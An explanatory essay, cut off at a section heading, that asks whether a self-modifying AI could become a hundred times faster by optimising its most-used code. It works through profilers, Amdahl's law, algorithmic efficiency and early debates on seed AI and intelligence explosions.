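# Can a Self-Modifying Mind Become 100 Times Faster by Optimising Its Most-Used Parts?

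## What does it mean to speed up a mind by optimising its most-used parts?

In software engineering, optimising a program means changing it so that it does the same job in less time or with fewer resources. Programmers usually look for the small part that takes up most of the running time and rewrite it. A self-modifying mind is an intelligent system that can change its code, the hardware it runs on, or its trained weights (the numbers a neural network learns from data). If it ran on a computer, such a mind could in principle optimise itself in the same way.

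Some forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a strong version of this idea. A mind finds and rewrites the parts of itself that run most often, improves by a factor of about 100 without new chips, and becomes far more capable. Versions of the argument are older than today's language models. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what has become 100 times better.

### How programmers find the slow part

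Suppose a shop runs a program every night that lists the day's 100,000 orders by price. In this made-up example, the program spends 80 seconds sorting the orders and 20 seconds reading them from disk and printing the list. The programmer does not know this split in advance and has to measure it with a profiler, a tool that records where a running program spends its time. The simplest kind interrupts the program at random moments and records which instruction it had reached. If 800 out of 1,000 interruptions land in the sorting routine, sorting takes about 80% of the time. Programmers call such a routine a hot spot.

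In the summer of 1970 the computer scientist Donald Knuth, with about a dozen students and people from the software industry, spent three months studying how people really used FORTRAN, a programming language popular with scientists. They mainly concluded that it was important to have a "profile", a table of how many times a program executes each statement in a typical run. These counts don't quite measure time, because one line may run a million times and still take less time than a single slow read from a disk. So "most-used", in the claim about minds, has to mean "takes most of the time", since a mind could otherwise make its busiest part a hundred times faster and gain almost nothing.

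Later profilers measure time as well as counts. The tool described in *gprof* adds the time spent in a small routine to the total for the larger routine that called it. The time spent in millions of calls to a price-comparing routine therefore appears under sorting, where the programmer can do something about it. The tool's developers built it while trying to improve a code generator, a program that writes programs.

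Programmers often quote a "90/10 rule", which says that 90% of the running time goes to 10% of the code. *Re: 90/10 rule... source?* (2004), a post to a compilers discussion group, suggests that the rule may be an urban legend. One of Knuth's examples reaches 90%, but many of the others are around 50%, with a few in the 70s. The post also cites a later study that found 88% of the time in 20% of the code. So hot spots are real, but their share of the running time varies a lot between programs, and a hot spot that takes 50% of the time is a much poorer target for optimisation than one that takes 90%.

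After rewriting the sort, the programmer checks that it still produces the same list, then profiles the program again. The new profile is very different. If sorting now takes 0.8 seconds, reading and printing take 20 of the 20.8-second total, so further work on the sort isn't worthwhile.

Software already does some of this without a programmer. Many compilers, the programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions, can take a profile from earlier runs and concentrate on the code that ran most. The just-in-time compilers in web browsers monitor a page's code while it runs, pick out the parts that repeat many times, and translate those into faster machine code. So it isn't unusual for a system to find and speed up its own hot spots. The claim is bold because of the size of the gain and the step from a faster program to a more capable mind.

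### Ways to make a part faster

There are roughly five, and the nightly sort can illustrate all of them.

- Better machine code keeps the steps of the sort as they are and expresses them in instructions that suit the processor better.
- A better algorithm reaches the same sorted list by a different series of steps, with less work.
- Stored results save the program from doing the same work twice: if the shop wants a fresh list every hour, the program can keep the last one and slot in only the new orders.
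- Lower precision means comparing prices rounded to the nearest pound, which take up less memory and move through the chip faster, at the cost of a few neighbours in the wrong order.
- Special-purpose hardware hands the job to a circuit that can compare and swap many prices at once.

The largest speedups usually come from switching to a better algorithm. Suppose the shop's program uses insertion sort, which takes each order in turn and moves it past its neighbours until it reaches its place. For n randomly arranged orders, this needs about n²/4 comparisons, or 2.5 billion for 100,000 orders. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs a number that grows as n log₂ n. Here that is about 1.6 million, roughly 1,600 times fewer. The program can't repeat this gain, because any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least about 1.5 million comparisons in the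 worst case, almost as many as merge sort already uses.

A speedup is always relative to a baseline, the version it is measured against, so an inefficient baseline can make the speedup look impressive. The AI company Anthropic gives each new version of its AI system, Claude, some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The rise is real progress because the starting code and the rules stayed the same. But Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it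 should not be read as a real-world training speedup.

The right method also depends on the data. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that the usual notation for an algorithm's running time leaves out constant factors, so an algorithm that looks faster on paper can be slower in practice. Insertion sort beats merge sort on very short lists, and on long lists that are already almost in order. Self-Aware Systems' *Self Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (2007), a Stanford talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, specifies what software would need in order to write its own code with the data in mind: a precise statement of the problem, the probability of each case it will have to solve, and a description of the hardware. From these it should produce provably correct code with the shortest expected running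 time. A self-modifying mind would be in a good position to estimate the probabilities, because it could record the problems it actually meets.

### Four things that "100 times" can mean

The phrase can refer to a single component. The sort drops from 80 seconds to 0.8, and its local speedup is 100.

It can also refer to how much sooner the whole system finishes the same work. The nightly program now takes 20.8 seconds instead of 100, an overall speedup of about 4.8, as given by Amdahl's law. Someone who says the program has become a hundred times faster is wrong by a factor of about 20, even though the programmer measured the sort correctly.

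The amount of computation a result requires is easy to confuse with speed. If the shop spread its sort over a hundred computers, it would have the list sooner but would save no computation. Switching to merge sort would save computation on any machine. AI researchers use the term algorithmic efficiency for how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the gain in efficiency at about 3 times a year for training a system to match a well-known image-recognition result of 2012. For recent models they cite a higher estimate of about 6 times a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by the research group Epoch AI. They write that most of the gain comes from many small changes, with few breakthroughs among them.

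Finally, "100 times" can be a claim about ability, meaning that the system solves harder problems than before. A faster sort produces the same list for the shop and will not pick out the fraudulent orders, but the 79 seconds it saves could go to a second program that tries to. Savings in computation can increase ability in the same way. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in a company video that Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model takes 100 units of computation to train and researchers find a way to do it with a quarter as much, the company can train the same model with 25 units, or use the full 100 to train a more intelligent model that would previously have needed 400.

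It is hard to say how much more intelligent a hundredfold saving in computation would make a mind. Genewein and colleagues describe two cases and do not claim to know which is closer to the truth. If ability grows in proportion to computation, the saving gives a hundredfold gain in ability, however ability is measured. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more computation than the last, the same saving gives two steps.

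There is evidence that AI systems can gain speed without gaining as much ability. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, looked at experiments in which many copies of an AI system work in parallel. More copies get through a set of problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly as their number grows and may level off. Naam acknowledges that the experimental data are still limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI and one of those who expected the most from it, also distinguished speed from intelligence. He had sketched a scenario in which AIs simply double their own speed at shorter and shorter intervals. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he rejected it as a realistic forecast, partly because it ignored "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed".

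Some definitions of intelligence blur the line between efficiency and ability. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, considered two agents that achieve their goals equally well, though one needs far more computing time and resources. The agent that needs less seems more intelligent, so they defined intelligence as optimisation power (roughly, the power to bring about what one prefers) divided by the resources used. By that definition, a mind that does everything it did before with a hundredth of the resources has become a hundred times more intelligent. But it still cannot solve any problem it couldn't solve before, unless it uses the freed resources to try. The definition is reasonable for some purposes, but a hundredfold gain by this measure does not mean a hundredfold rise in what the mind can do.

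### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defines his term "seed AI" as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The *Seed AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, is stricter and requires that the AI rewrite its own source code without human help. Yudkowsky doesn't require this in his paper. He expects human programmers to do most of the work for a long time, while the young AI improves small parts of itself against simple performance measures that the programmers supply.

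That early stage looks very much like the optimisation of hot spots, and Yudkowsky thought little of it. The paper describes several levels of understanding. At the lowest, the AI can change code without changing the algorithm, as a compiler does. At the next, it understands the purpose of a piece of code well enough to replace one algorithm with another, such as insertion sort with merge sort. Higher up, it can connect a simple measure of mental usefulness, such as how fast a concept comes to mind, with particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones. At the top, it understands how its code produces intelligence and can add a new kind of mental process. On this account, optimising a program makes it faster but doesn't improve its design, and Yudkowsky expected the big gains to come from the higher levels.

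In recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. Yampolskiy says such a system "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory does not count, because it does not make the system better at improving itself. The shop's faster sort does not count either, because a program that lists orders does not write sorting routines. But if a program that writes and tests code spends most of its time sorting through candidate rewrites, speeding up its own sort lets it reach the next improvement sooner, which is at least a weak form of recursive self-improvement.

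Recent writers define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows for a looser arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It warns that changing one component may not improve a system's general ability to do research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) similarly counts a system as improving recursively only if it improves the research process itself, not just the products of research. It argues that AI agents already make the training and running of models more efficient, while the efficiency of the research that produces those gains stays fixed.

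### Why forecasters care

The hundredfold claim is attractive because it skips the slow work of designing and making chips and building data centres. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes a little over eleven years. Algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, which shortens the time to roughly two and a half to four years. A mind that found a hundredfold improvement in its own code could gain it as fast as it could write and test the changes, and each computer already running it would then do the work of a hundred. Its owners could run a hundred times as many copies or train a much larger successor. These gains assume that the whole system becomes a hundred times more efficient, and they would be far smaller if only one part sped up a hundredfold,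 as the shop's sort did.

Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe it as a runaway feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, which speed up the research further. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from the research organisation where Davidson works, warns that an explosion that needs no new chips or factories would be faster and harder to govern than one that does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to make so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Naam thinks today's feedback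 loop is probably too weak to produce such rapid progress, because improving AI has diminishing returns at every step.

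## Who expected hundredfold gains, and on what argument?

The figure of 100 dates back to at least 1998, when it appeared in an argument about what happens after an AI reaches human level. The philosopher Max More was sure that people would eventually build such an AI, but doubted that it would immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He subtitled the page "A Series of Educated Guesses", and on 7 September he posted long extracts, including the passage with the figure, to a mailing list for futurists under the title *Human AI to superhuman*.

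### A hundred brains' worth of computing power

Nobody knew how much computing power the first seed AI would need, but Yudkowsky supposed that even a crude, almost unconscious version could take a hundred times the power of the human brain. He reasoned that because nobody understood how genes direct the brain to wire up its own circuits, programmers would have to use a clumsy imitation. Such an AI might take up a tenth of the internet of 2018 and still run very slowly.

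The waste would later become an advantage, because once the AI could program itself as efficiently as the brain wires itself, its old intelligence would occupy only 1% of its hardware, leaving the other 99% free for something else.

If the first version needs 100 brains' worth of computing power to do what an efficient version does with one, then becoming efficient is a hundredfold gain. That figure comes directly from a guess about how inefficiently people would write the first version. Strictly, the efficient version needs 1% of the first version's power only if the mind is of about human level. A crude, almost unconscious mind should need less than one brain's worth of efficient hardware, which would make the gain larger.

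Yudkowsky then made the opposite guess, that human programmers might be more efficient than the brain's wiring process. The first seed AI might then match a person with a tenth of a brain's computing power. It would have no spare hardware to free up and could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. The hardware required differs by a factor of 1,000 between the two guesses, and he had no evidence for choosing between them.

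The gain in this passage is a saving in the computation needed for everything the AI does, and it doesn't depend on how often any part runs. Yudkowsky expected little from an AI that could only speed up the parts it already had. He thought that an AI without an understanding of its own architecture, or overall design, could only "optimize optimizers" and would get stuck there. He expected the large gains to come once it could redesign itself.

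He did argue for the next step, from spare hardware to greater ability. He thought that if a person had more neurons for an ability, that ability would become faster, search more widely and pick out finer detail. He considered this highly probable because of things he had witnessed himself, but admitted that it was hard to prove. He also cited the chess computer Deep Thought as a case where putting enough computation into a simple search produced a real improvement in quality. An AI could even trade speed for ability by running at a tenth of its speed and searching ten times as much. The chess example is sound, but chess is unusually well suited to search, because the rules define every legal move and a program can keep searching deeper for as long as it has time.

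Yudkowsky acknowledged that More's doubt had some force, because people all have roughly the same intelligence and perhaps every improving mind gets stuck at about that level. But he answered that people can't use their intelligence to rewire their own brains, so the human case doesn't show what would happen to a mind that can.

### Hanson's objection: big wins are rare

The economist Robin Hanson replied the next day, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*. He asked what Yudkowsky's expectations rested on, if not on other cases in which intelligence had grown. Hanson thought the large growth in human capability over the last hundred thousand years was highly relevant. Smarter people are better at carrying out any given improvement, he argued, but they try the easy, large improvements first, leaving the harder ones for later. Easy, large improvements are also very rare, and most growth comes from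 accumulating many small ones. He added that the whole world economy improves together, with no single creature improving itself alone. He accepted that an AI could change its own design more easily than people can, but saw no reason to expect that it would find a long run of large improvements there.

Small improvements can still compound into a hundredfold gain. It would take 49 successive rewrites that each made the whole mind 10% faster, or 463 that each made it 1% faster. Hanson's objection doesn't rule out a factor of 100, but it means the gain would depend on there being many improvements to find and on how long each takes to find and test.

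Yudkowsky answered the same day that the comparison with human history fails, because evolution improved human beings while a seed AI would improve itself. He expected sudden leaps with long stalls between them, since each gain in intelligence either brings enough extra efficiency to keep the process going or doesn't. He saw the history of AI similarly, as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". His list of wins included neural networks and EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could be used to improve the rules themselves. He expected a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before the first leap.

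Two days later, Hanson (1998) proposed a test in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. He added that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Hanson accepted that the rate of growth had changed sharply at some points in human history, but argued that the level had not jumped with it. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years.

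Yudkowsky answered the challenge by writing down the insights in about a sentence each. He replied that one big insight can still take years to understand, as with general relativity, whose central idea fits into two sentences. He thought Lenat was wrong. Lenat's next project, Cyc, had set out to collect a huge number of small pieces of common-sense knowledge, and it had failed all its major goals. Yudkowsky then listed what he expected to happen and marked where the guesses began, and the "sudden snap of optimization" comes after that mark.

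Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measurements, and later developments have supported parts of both views. Neural networks, which were on Yudkowsky's list, became the basis of modern AI, while Cyc did not. But Genewein and colleagues found that most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency within neural networks has come from many small changes, which is much closer to Hanson's picture. Hanson's point about levels and rates also still holds. A hundredfold gain within weeks would be a jump in level, which has no precedent, and Yudkowsky's answer was that a self-improving mind would be unlike anything before it.

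### "An obvious step but a tiny one"

Four years later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described what he thought optimising existing code could do for a seed AI. He wrote that optimising compilers were "an obvious step but a tiny one".

The paper divides self-improvement into four epochs. In the first, the AI applies a limited set of rigid routines everywhere, and improvement stops once it has taken every opportunity those routines can find. In the second, the AI searches for improvements, and extra computing power sometimes finds a few more, but the searching required grows exponentially with the number of improvements. If each improvement took ten times as much searching as the one before, a search a hundred times faster would find two more. In the third, the AI can always see plenty of possible improvements (many of them perhaps minor), but only the human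 programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. In the fourth, the AI's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to do so.

Rewriting hot spots for speed belongs mostly to the first epoch, or to the second if the AI has to search for its rewrites. So the writer who supplied the hundredfold figure placed this kind of optimisation near the bottom of his own scale, although people now associate the figure with it.

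He did see one reason why a machine might gain more from low-level work than people do. Compilers can beat human programmers at it because they are fast and don't get bored, so they can do far more work on each line. A person can still sometimes win on a small, time-critical piece of code, but hardly anyone does this for a whole program. A more advanced AI could optimise every part of itself this thoroughly, including its higher-level design.

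The larger factors the paper mentions come from hardware. A successful project might attract enough money to buy or rent a cluster with perhaps hundreds of times the computing power. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip carries out billions of steps, so an AI might do its simple, routine thinking orders of magnitude faster than a person. This second speedup does apply to one part of a mind, but it is relative to a human, and the AI would have it from the start without rewriting anything.

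### Large numbers from algorithms and hardware

The best evidence that software alone can improve by more than a factor of 100 comes from Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He quotes a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on a benchmark production-planning problem, on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. Algorithms for mixed integer programming, which looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, improved by a factor of roughly 30,000 between 1991 and 2008.

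These gains apply to the whole task, so they are worth more than a hundredfold gain in one routine. They were also slow. A factor of 43,000 over 15 years is about a doubling each year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain takes six and a half years of researchers' work. A planning problem can also be stated exactly, and a program can check how good its answer is. It's hard to know whether a mind's software has nearly as much room for improvement.

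In Sotala's simplest example of an AI improving its own algorithms, the AI comes across a published paper describing a better version of an algorithm it already uses, and swaps it in. That could be very quick, but the AI would gain only what somebody else had already discovered, and only in the parts that use the algorithm. Sotala is also cautious about hardware. Extra processors speed up only the work they can share, so a mind with thousands of times more computing power might think only modestly faster. It might instead be able to keep more things in mind at once, which would make it more capable but not much faster.

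Loosemore (2011), writing with fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, defines an "intelligence explosion" as a rise from human level to something like 100 or 1,000 times that level. They distinguish thinking faster from thinking more deeply, and say that greater depth is probably harder to achieve and may run into limits that nobody understands. So they rely mainly on speed. They suggest that, because nerve signals are slow, sending the same signals through silicon and copper might make a brain 1,000 times faster. They add that if an AI's software proved too complicated for it to improve, it could develop faster hardware instead.

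This argument is meant to work even if optimising code achieves nothing. Its weakness is that an AI running on ordinary chips already has the silicon and copper, so it can gain the factor of 1,000 only if it starts out exchanging signals about as slowly as neurons do. The paper describes a hypothetical machine like that at one point. But an AI that needs a whole supercomputer to keep up with a person has no such unused speed, and would have to wait for better chips.

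Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, came closer to Yudkowsky's guess that the first version would be wasteful. He thought a mature AI's highly optimised software might match a person on 10 to 100 trillion operations a second, and that early versions would need more. He didn't say how much more, so his estimate gives no factor for the gain. He gave a definite figure only for hardware. He expected Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, to make the same software run 1,000 times faster on a machine of the same price within ten years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold gain would take 17 years.

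Hall also asked whether a faster mind would be more able. He suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might go on to improve itself without limit. On that view, the effect of a hundredfold speedup depends on how able the AI already is.

*Levels of AI self-improvement*, an online article, lists expected gains of 100 to 1,000 times from specialised chips, perhaps the same or more from extra computers, 2 to 5 times from faster processors, and about 20% from compilers that optimise their own code. It then supposes that gains at different levels could multiply, up to a factor of at least 2 × 10³⁰. Most of these numbers have no calculation behind them, and the multiplication works only if each gain applies to the whole mind. If a special chip speeds up one routine and a better algorithm speeds up another, the two factors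 do not multiply.

### Putting effort where it pays

Omohundro's 2007 Stanford talk comes closest to an argument about the most-used parts. He asked whether a self-improving system should optimise all of its code or "highly optimize only the parts that are more important", and he took the answer from economics.

Suppose programs A and B share a fixed amount of memory. Each runs faster with more of it, for example because it can store answers it needs repeatedly, but each extra megabyte helps less than the last. If moving a megabyte from B to A would make A three seconds faster and B one second slower, the system should move it. It should keep moving memory until the gain to A equals the loss to B. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle and applied it to memory, to the time spent on learning or on compiling code, to the accuracy of each calculation, and to hardware design.

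A mind can use the principle to decide where to work next, but not to predict how much faster it will become. The principle is also a reason to doubt that a well-run mind could gain much from optimising its busiest parts. Once the system has balanced its resources, no part remains where extra effort would bring unusually large gains. If a component could still become a hundred times faster with little effort, that suggests nobody had balanced the system before. This might well be true of an early AI that people built in a hurry.

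One factor in the talk does concern software. In 2002 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a program that solves any well-defined problem and, on large enough examples, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible method. It spends nearly all its time running the best method it has found so far, and the rest searching for a proof that another is faster. Omohundro said that the result wasn't directly practical. A mind built this way couldn't become a hundred times faster on large problems by changing its algorithms, because the best possible ones would be only about five times faster. For a mind built any other way, the result doesn't show how much faster better algorithms could make it.

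Much of Omohundro's other work on the subject is about motive. Omohundro (2008) argues that AI systems will want to improve themselves because a change to their own software lasts, and so helps with everything they do afterwards. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists efficiency first among four drives he expects such systems to have. If he is right, an AI would look hard for savings in its own code, but this doesn't establish how large those savings would be.

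Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, thinks that much of this optimisation work is already under way. When Tyler began programming, in machine code on a computer with 32K of memory, optimisation and memory management took up a lot of a programmer's time. Machines now do most of it. Tyler regards people and their machines as a single system that already improves itself, and expects no sudden speedup when people drop out, since machines will be writing most of the code by then and human reviews will become rarer only gradually. The essay doesn't estimate how much faster software could become, but the history it describes affects the baseline for any estimate, because an AI whose code has been through a modern compiler has already had the routine optimisations and can't gain from them again.

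### What would have to be true

None of these writers derives a factor of 100 from speeding up a mind's most-used parts, and the figure seems to circulate without a derivation. A derivation would start from a profile of the mind and an estimate of how much faster each part could become. Nobody could have produced one in 1998, because there was no such mind to profile. Engineers can profile today's AI systems, so they can now check the claim's premises.

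- The system has to be very wasteful to begin with. If skilled engineers have already tuned its busiest code, it is closer to Yudkowsky's second guess, in which there is no spare hardware to free up.
- The waste has to be in parts that take nearly all of the running time, or a hundredfold gain in those parts will do much less for the whole.
- Improvements have to keep coming for long enough to multiply to 100, whether they arrive in a few leaps or in hundreds of small steps.
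- The computation that the system saves has to make it more able, and not only quicker at what it could already do.
- For the runaway version of the claim, each round of improvement also has to make the next one easier, by enough to make up for the easy wins that have gone.

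## How much does the whole gain when one part becomes 100 times faster?

Amdahl's law, the formula behind the shop's overall speedup of 4.8, works for any job whose parts run one after another.

### Deriving the formula

Let the whole job take 1 unit of time, and let p be the share that goes to the part somebody is about to improve. Everything else takes 1 − p. If the part becomes s times faster, it now takes p/s, while everything else takes as long as before. The new total is therefore (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

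overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shop, p is 0.8 and s is 100. The new total is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, and 1/0.208 is about 4.8.

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches but never reaches 1/(1 − p). Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function took no time at all, the program would be only four times faster.

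| Part's share of the time | Overall speedup if the part is 100 times faster | Overall speedup if the part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

For the whole mind to become 100 times faster, the new total has to be 0.01. If s is 100, p must be 1, so the part would have to be the whole mind. Even if the part became instantaneous, it would need to have taken 99% of the original time, and slightly more if it still took any time after the change. Measured programs rarely spend that much of their time in one part. Many of the hot spots in Knuth's FORTRAN study took about half the running time, so making one of them 100 times faster would make the program about twice as fast. The later study found 88% of the time in 20% of the code, and making that code 100 times faster would make the whole program 7.8 times faster. The same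 calculation applies to larger undertakings, such as training Google's Gemini models or AI research as a whole.

### Amdahl's argument

In the 1960s, Gene Amdahl, who designed IBM's System/360 computers, argued against engineers who thought that single processors had reached their limits and that the way forward was to connect many of them. He wrote that about 40% of the instructions in real production work went on managing data, and that this "housekeeping" apparently had to run in sequence (Amdahl, 1967). The share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The machine could therefore run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest of the work. The formula gives much the same range, with a limit of 5 times if housekeeping falls to 20% of the work (1/0.2)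 and 7.5 times if it falls to 13.3% (1/0.133).

The paper contains no equations, but according to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), the formula was on the slides for Amdahl's debate with Daniel Slotnick the year the paper came out. They debated the ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer. Amdahl expected its operating system to take 25 to 45% of the processors' time, and concluded that 64 processors would make it only two to four times faster. With s = 64, the formula gives speedups of 3.8 for 25% and 2.2 for 45%. Three years later, in a report for the RAND Corporation, Willis Ware gave the formula the name still used today, "Amdahl's law".

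In that debate, s was a number of processors. Hill and Marty's *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* states the modern version, in which s can be the speedup from any improvement to any fraction of a computation. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) objects that the law assumes identical processors and a fixed split between serial and parallel work, whereas today's chips mix several kinds of unit. The assumption of identical processors matters only when s is a processor count, since an engineer can get both p and s by timing the program. The law does assume a fixed split, and most ways around it depend on changing that split.

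### A mind with four parts

A hypothetical mind spends 100 seconds on a typical problem. It searches its memory for 60 seconds, compares possible plans for 25, checks the best plan for 10 and puts the answer into words for 5. It then makes each part 100 times faster, starting with the one that takes the most time.

| Parts made 100 times faster | Time per problem | Overall speedup | Largest share of the new time |
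|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 s | 1 | Memory search, 60% |
| Memory search | 40.6 s | 2.5 | Comparing plans, 62% |
| Also comparing plans | 15.85 s | 6.3 | Checking, 63% |
| Also checking | 5.95 s | 16.8 | Wording, 84% |
| Also wording | 1 s | 100 | Memory search, 60% |

Most of the speedup comes from the last rewrite, which speeds up wording, the part the mind uses least. Wording took only 5% of the time at the start, yet speeding it up raises the overall factor from 16.8 to 100. This rewrite saves less than 5 seconds, compared with 59.4 for the first, but it raises the factor more because a speedup is a ratio and only a few seconds remain by then.

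Wording seems to contribute the most only because it was optimised last. If the mind optimised the parts in the opposite order, the overall speedup would be 1.05, then 1.17, 1.7 and finally 100, and memory search would seem to contribute nearly all of it. The mind can optimise the parts in any order, but it has to optimise all of them to become 100 times faster.

This counts against optimising only the most-used parts. The two busiest parts of this mind take 85% of its time, and making both 100 times faster makes the whole mind only 6.3 times faster. Reaching 100 times requires a further factor of 16, which has to come from parts that took little time in the first profile.

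Those parts may also be harder to improve. Amdahl wrote of the bottlenecks earlier engineers had left: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." He added that engineers had got past every obstacle so far, so he wasn't predicting that progress would stop. But if wording could become only twice as fast, the invented mind would be 29 times faster overall instead of 100.

### Why the profile needs measuring again

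In the invented mind, simple arithmetic gives each part's new share of the running time after each rewrite. An engineer with a real program has to measure these shares, because changing one part often affects the others and the changed part may speed up less than planned.

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five AI agents on two computers. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with other programs, called tools, which might search the web or run code. The tools mostly run on an ordinary processor and the model on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. On the computer with the slower GPU, a coding agent spent 38% of its time running code on one set of tasks and 25% on another. With the faster GPU, the share rose to as much as 65%. An engineer relying on the first measurements would have kept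 tuning the model after most of the time had moved to the tools.

A profile can also overstate the possible gain even before anything has changed. In *Coz*, Curtsinger and Berger (2015) wrote a small program in which two routines run side by side, one for about 6.7 seconds and the other for about 6.4. An ordinary profiler attributes 55% of the time to the longer routine, so Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 2.2. But removing that routine makes the program only 4.5% faster, because the program still has to wait for the other one.

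Curtsinger and Berger's profiler, Coz, estimates how much faster a program would run if a given line of code were sped up, before anyone changes the code. Coz can't make the line itself run faster, so it briefly pauses the rest of the program each time the line runs, which has the same relative effect. In some programs, they found lines that would slow the whole program down if they ran faster, because those lines would interfere with other work more often. They call this "surprisingly common". Amdahl's formula never predicts such a slowdown, because it treats the running time of the rest of the program as fixed.

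### What the law rules out, and some ways round it

Under Amdahl's law, if the parts of a fixed job run one after another, speeding up only a part that takes less than 99% of the time can't make the whole job 100 times faster. The law doesn't limit what a mind could gain by changing all of its parts. It also can't be used to predict how able the mind will become, because its formula contains only times. Nor does it fix each part's share of the time, and the Dr. Dobb's article *Break Amdahl's Law!* points out that programmers can change those shares too.

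One way is to find an algorithm that removes work from several parts at once. Suppose the invented mind considers 1,000 plans for each problem, and its memory searches, comparisons and checks take time in proportion to the number of plans. A quick test that discards 990 of the plans at the start would cut the time for those three parts from 95 seconds to 0.95. Wording would still take 5 seconds, so the overall speedup would be 16.8, the same as the mind got from three separate rewrites. If the test itself took a second, the speedup would fall to 14.4. The test might also discard the best plan.

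Accepting a slightly worse answer can save far more work than that. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of cities. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Closing that last gap can take an enormous amount of computation, which a mind can skip if it doesn't need the perfect route. Careful coding and specialised hardware can also bring gains of several orders of magnitude, according to the essay, but a mind would get the full benefit only if nearly all of its work ran on the improved code or hardware.

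A change to one part can make another unnecessary. If the new memory search were so reliable that the mind could stop checking its plans, the first rewrite would save the 10 seconds of checking as well. Each problem would then take 30.6 seconds, an overall speedup of 3.3 instead of 2.5. In the formula, removing the checking is the same as making it infinitely fast.

Running the parts at the same time also helps. The formula adds up their times because it assumes they run one after another. If all four could run at once on separate hardware, a problem would take as long as the slowest part, which is 60 seconds before any rewriting. Making memory search 100 times faster would cut this to 25 seconds. Making all four parts 100 times faster would cut it to 0.6 seconds, an overall speedup of 167 times.

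But the mind can't check a plan it hasn't made yet, and real agents have the same difficulty. *SPORK* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce agents' waiting time, reports that only 15 to 25% of tool calls in two standard tests could run in parallel with the previous call.

### Larger problems in the same time

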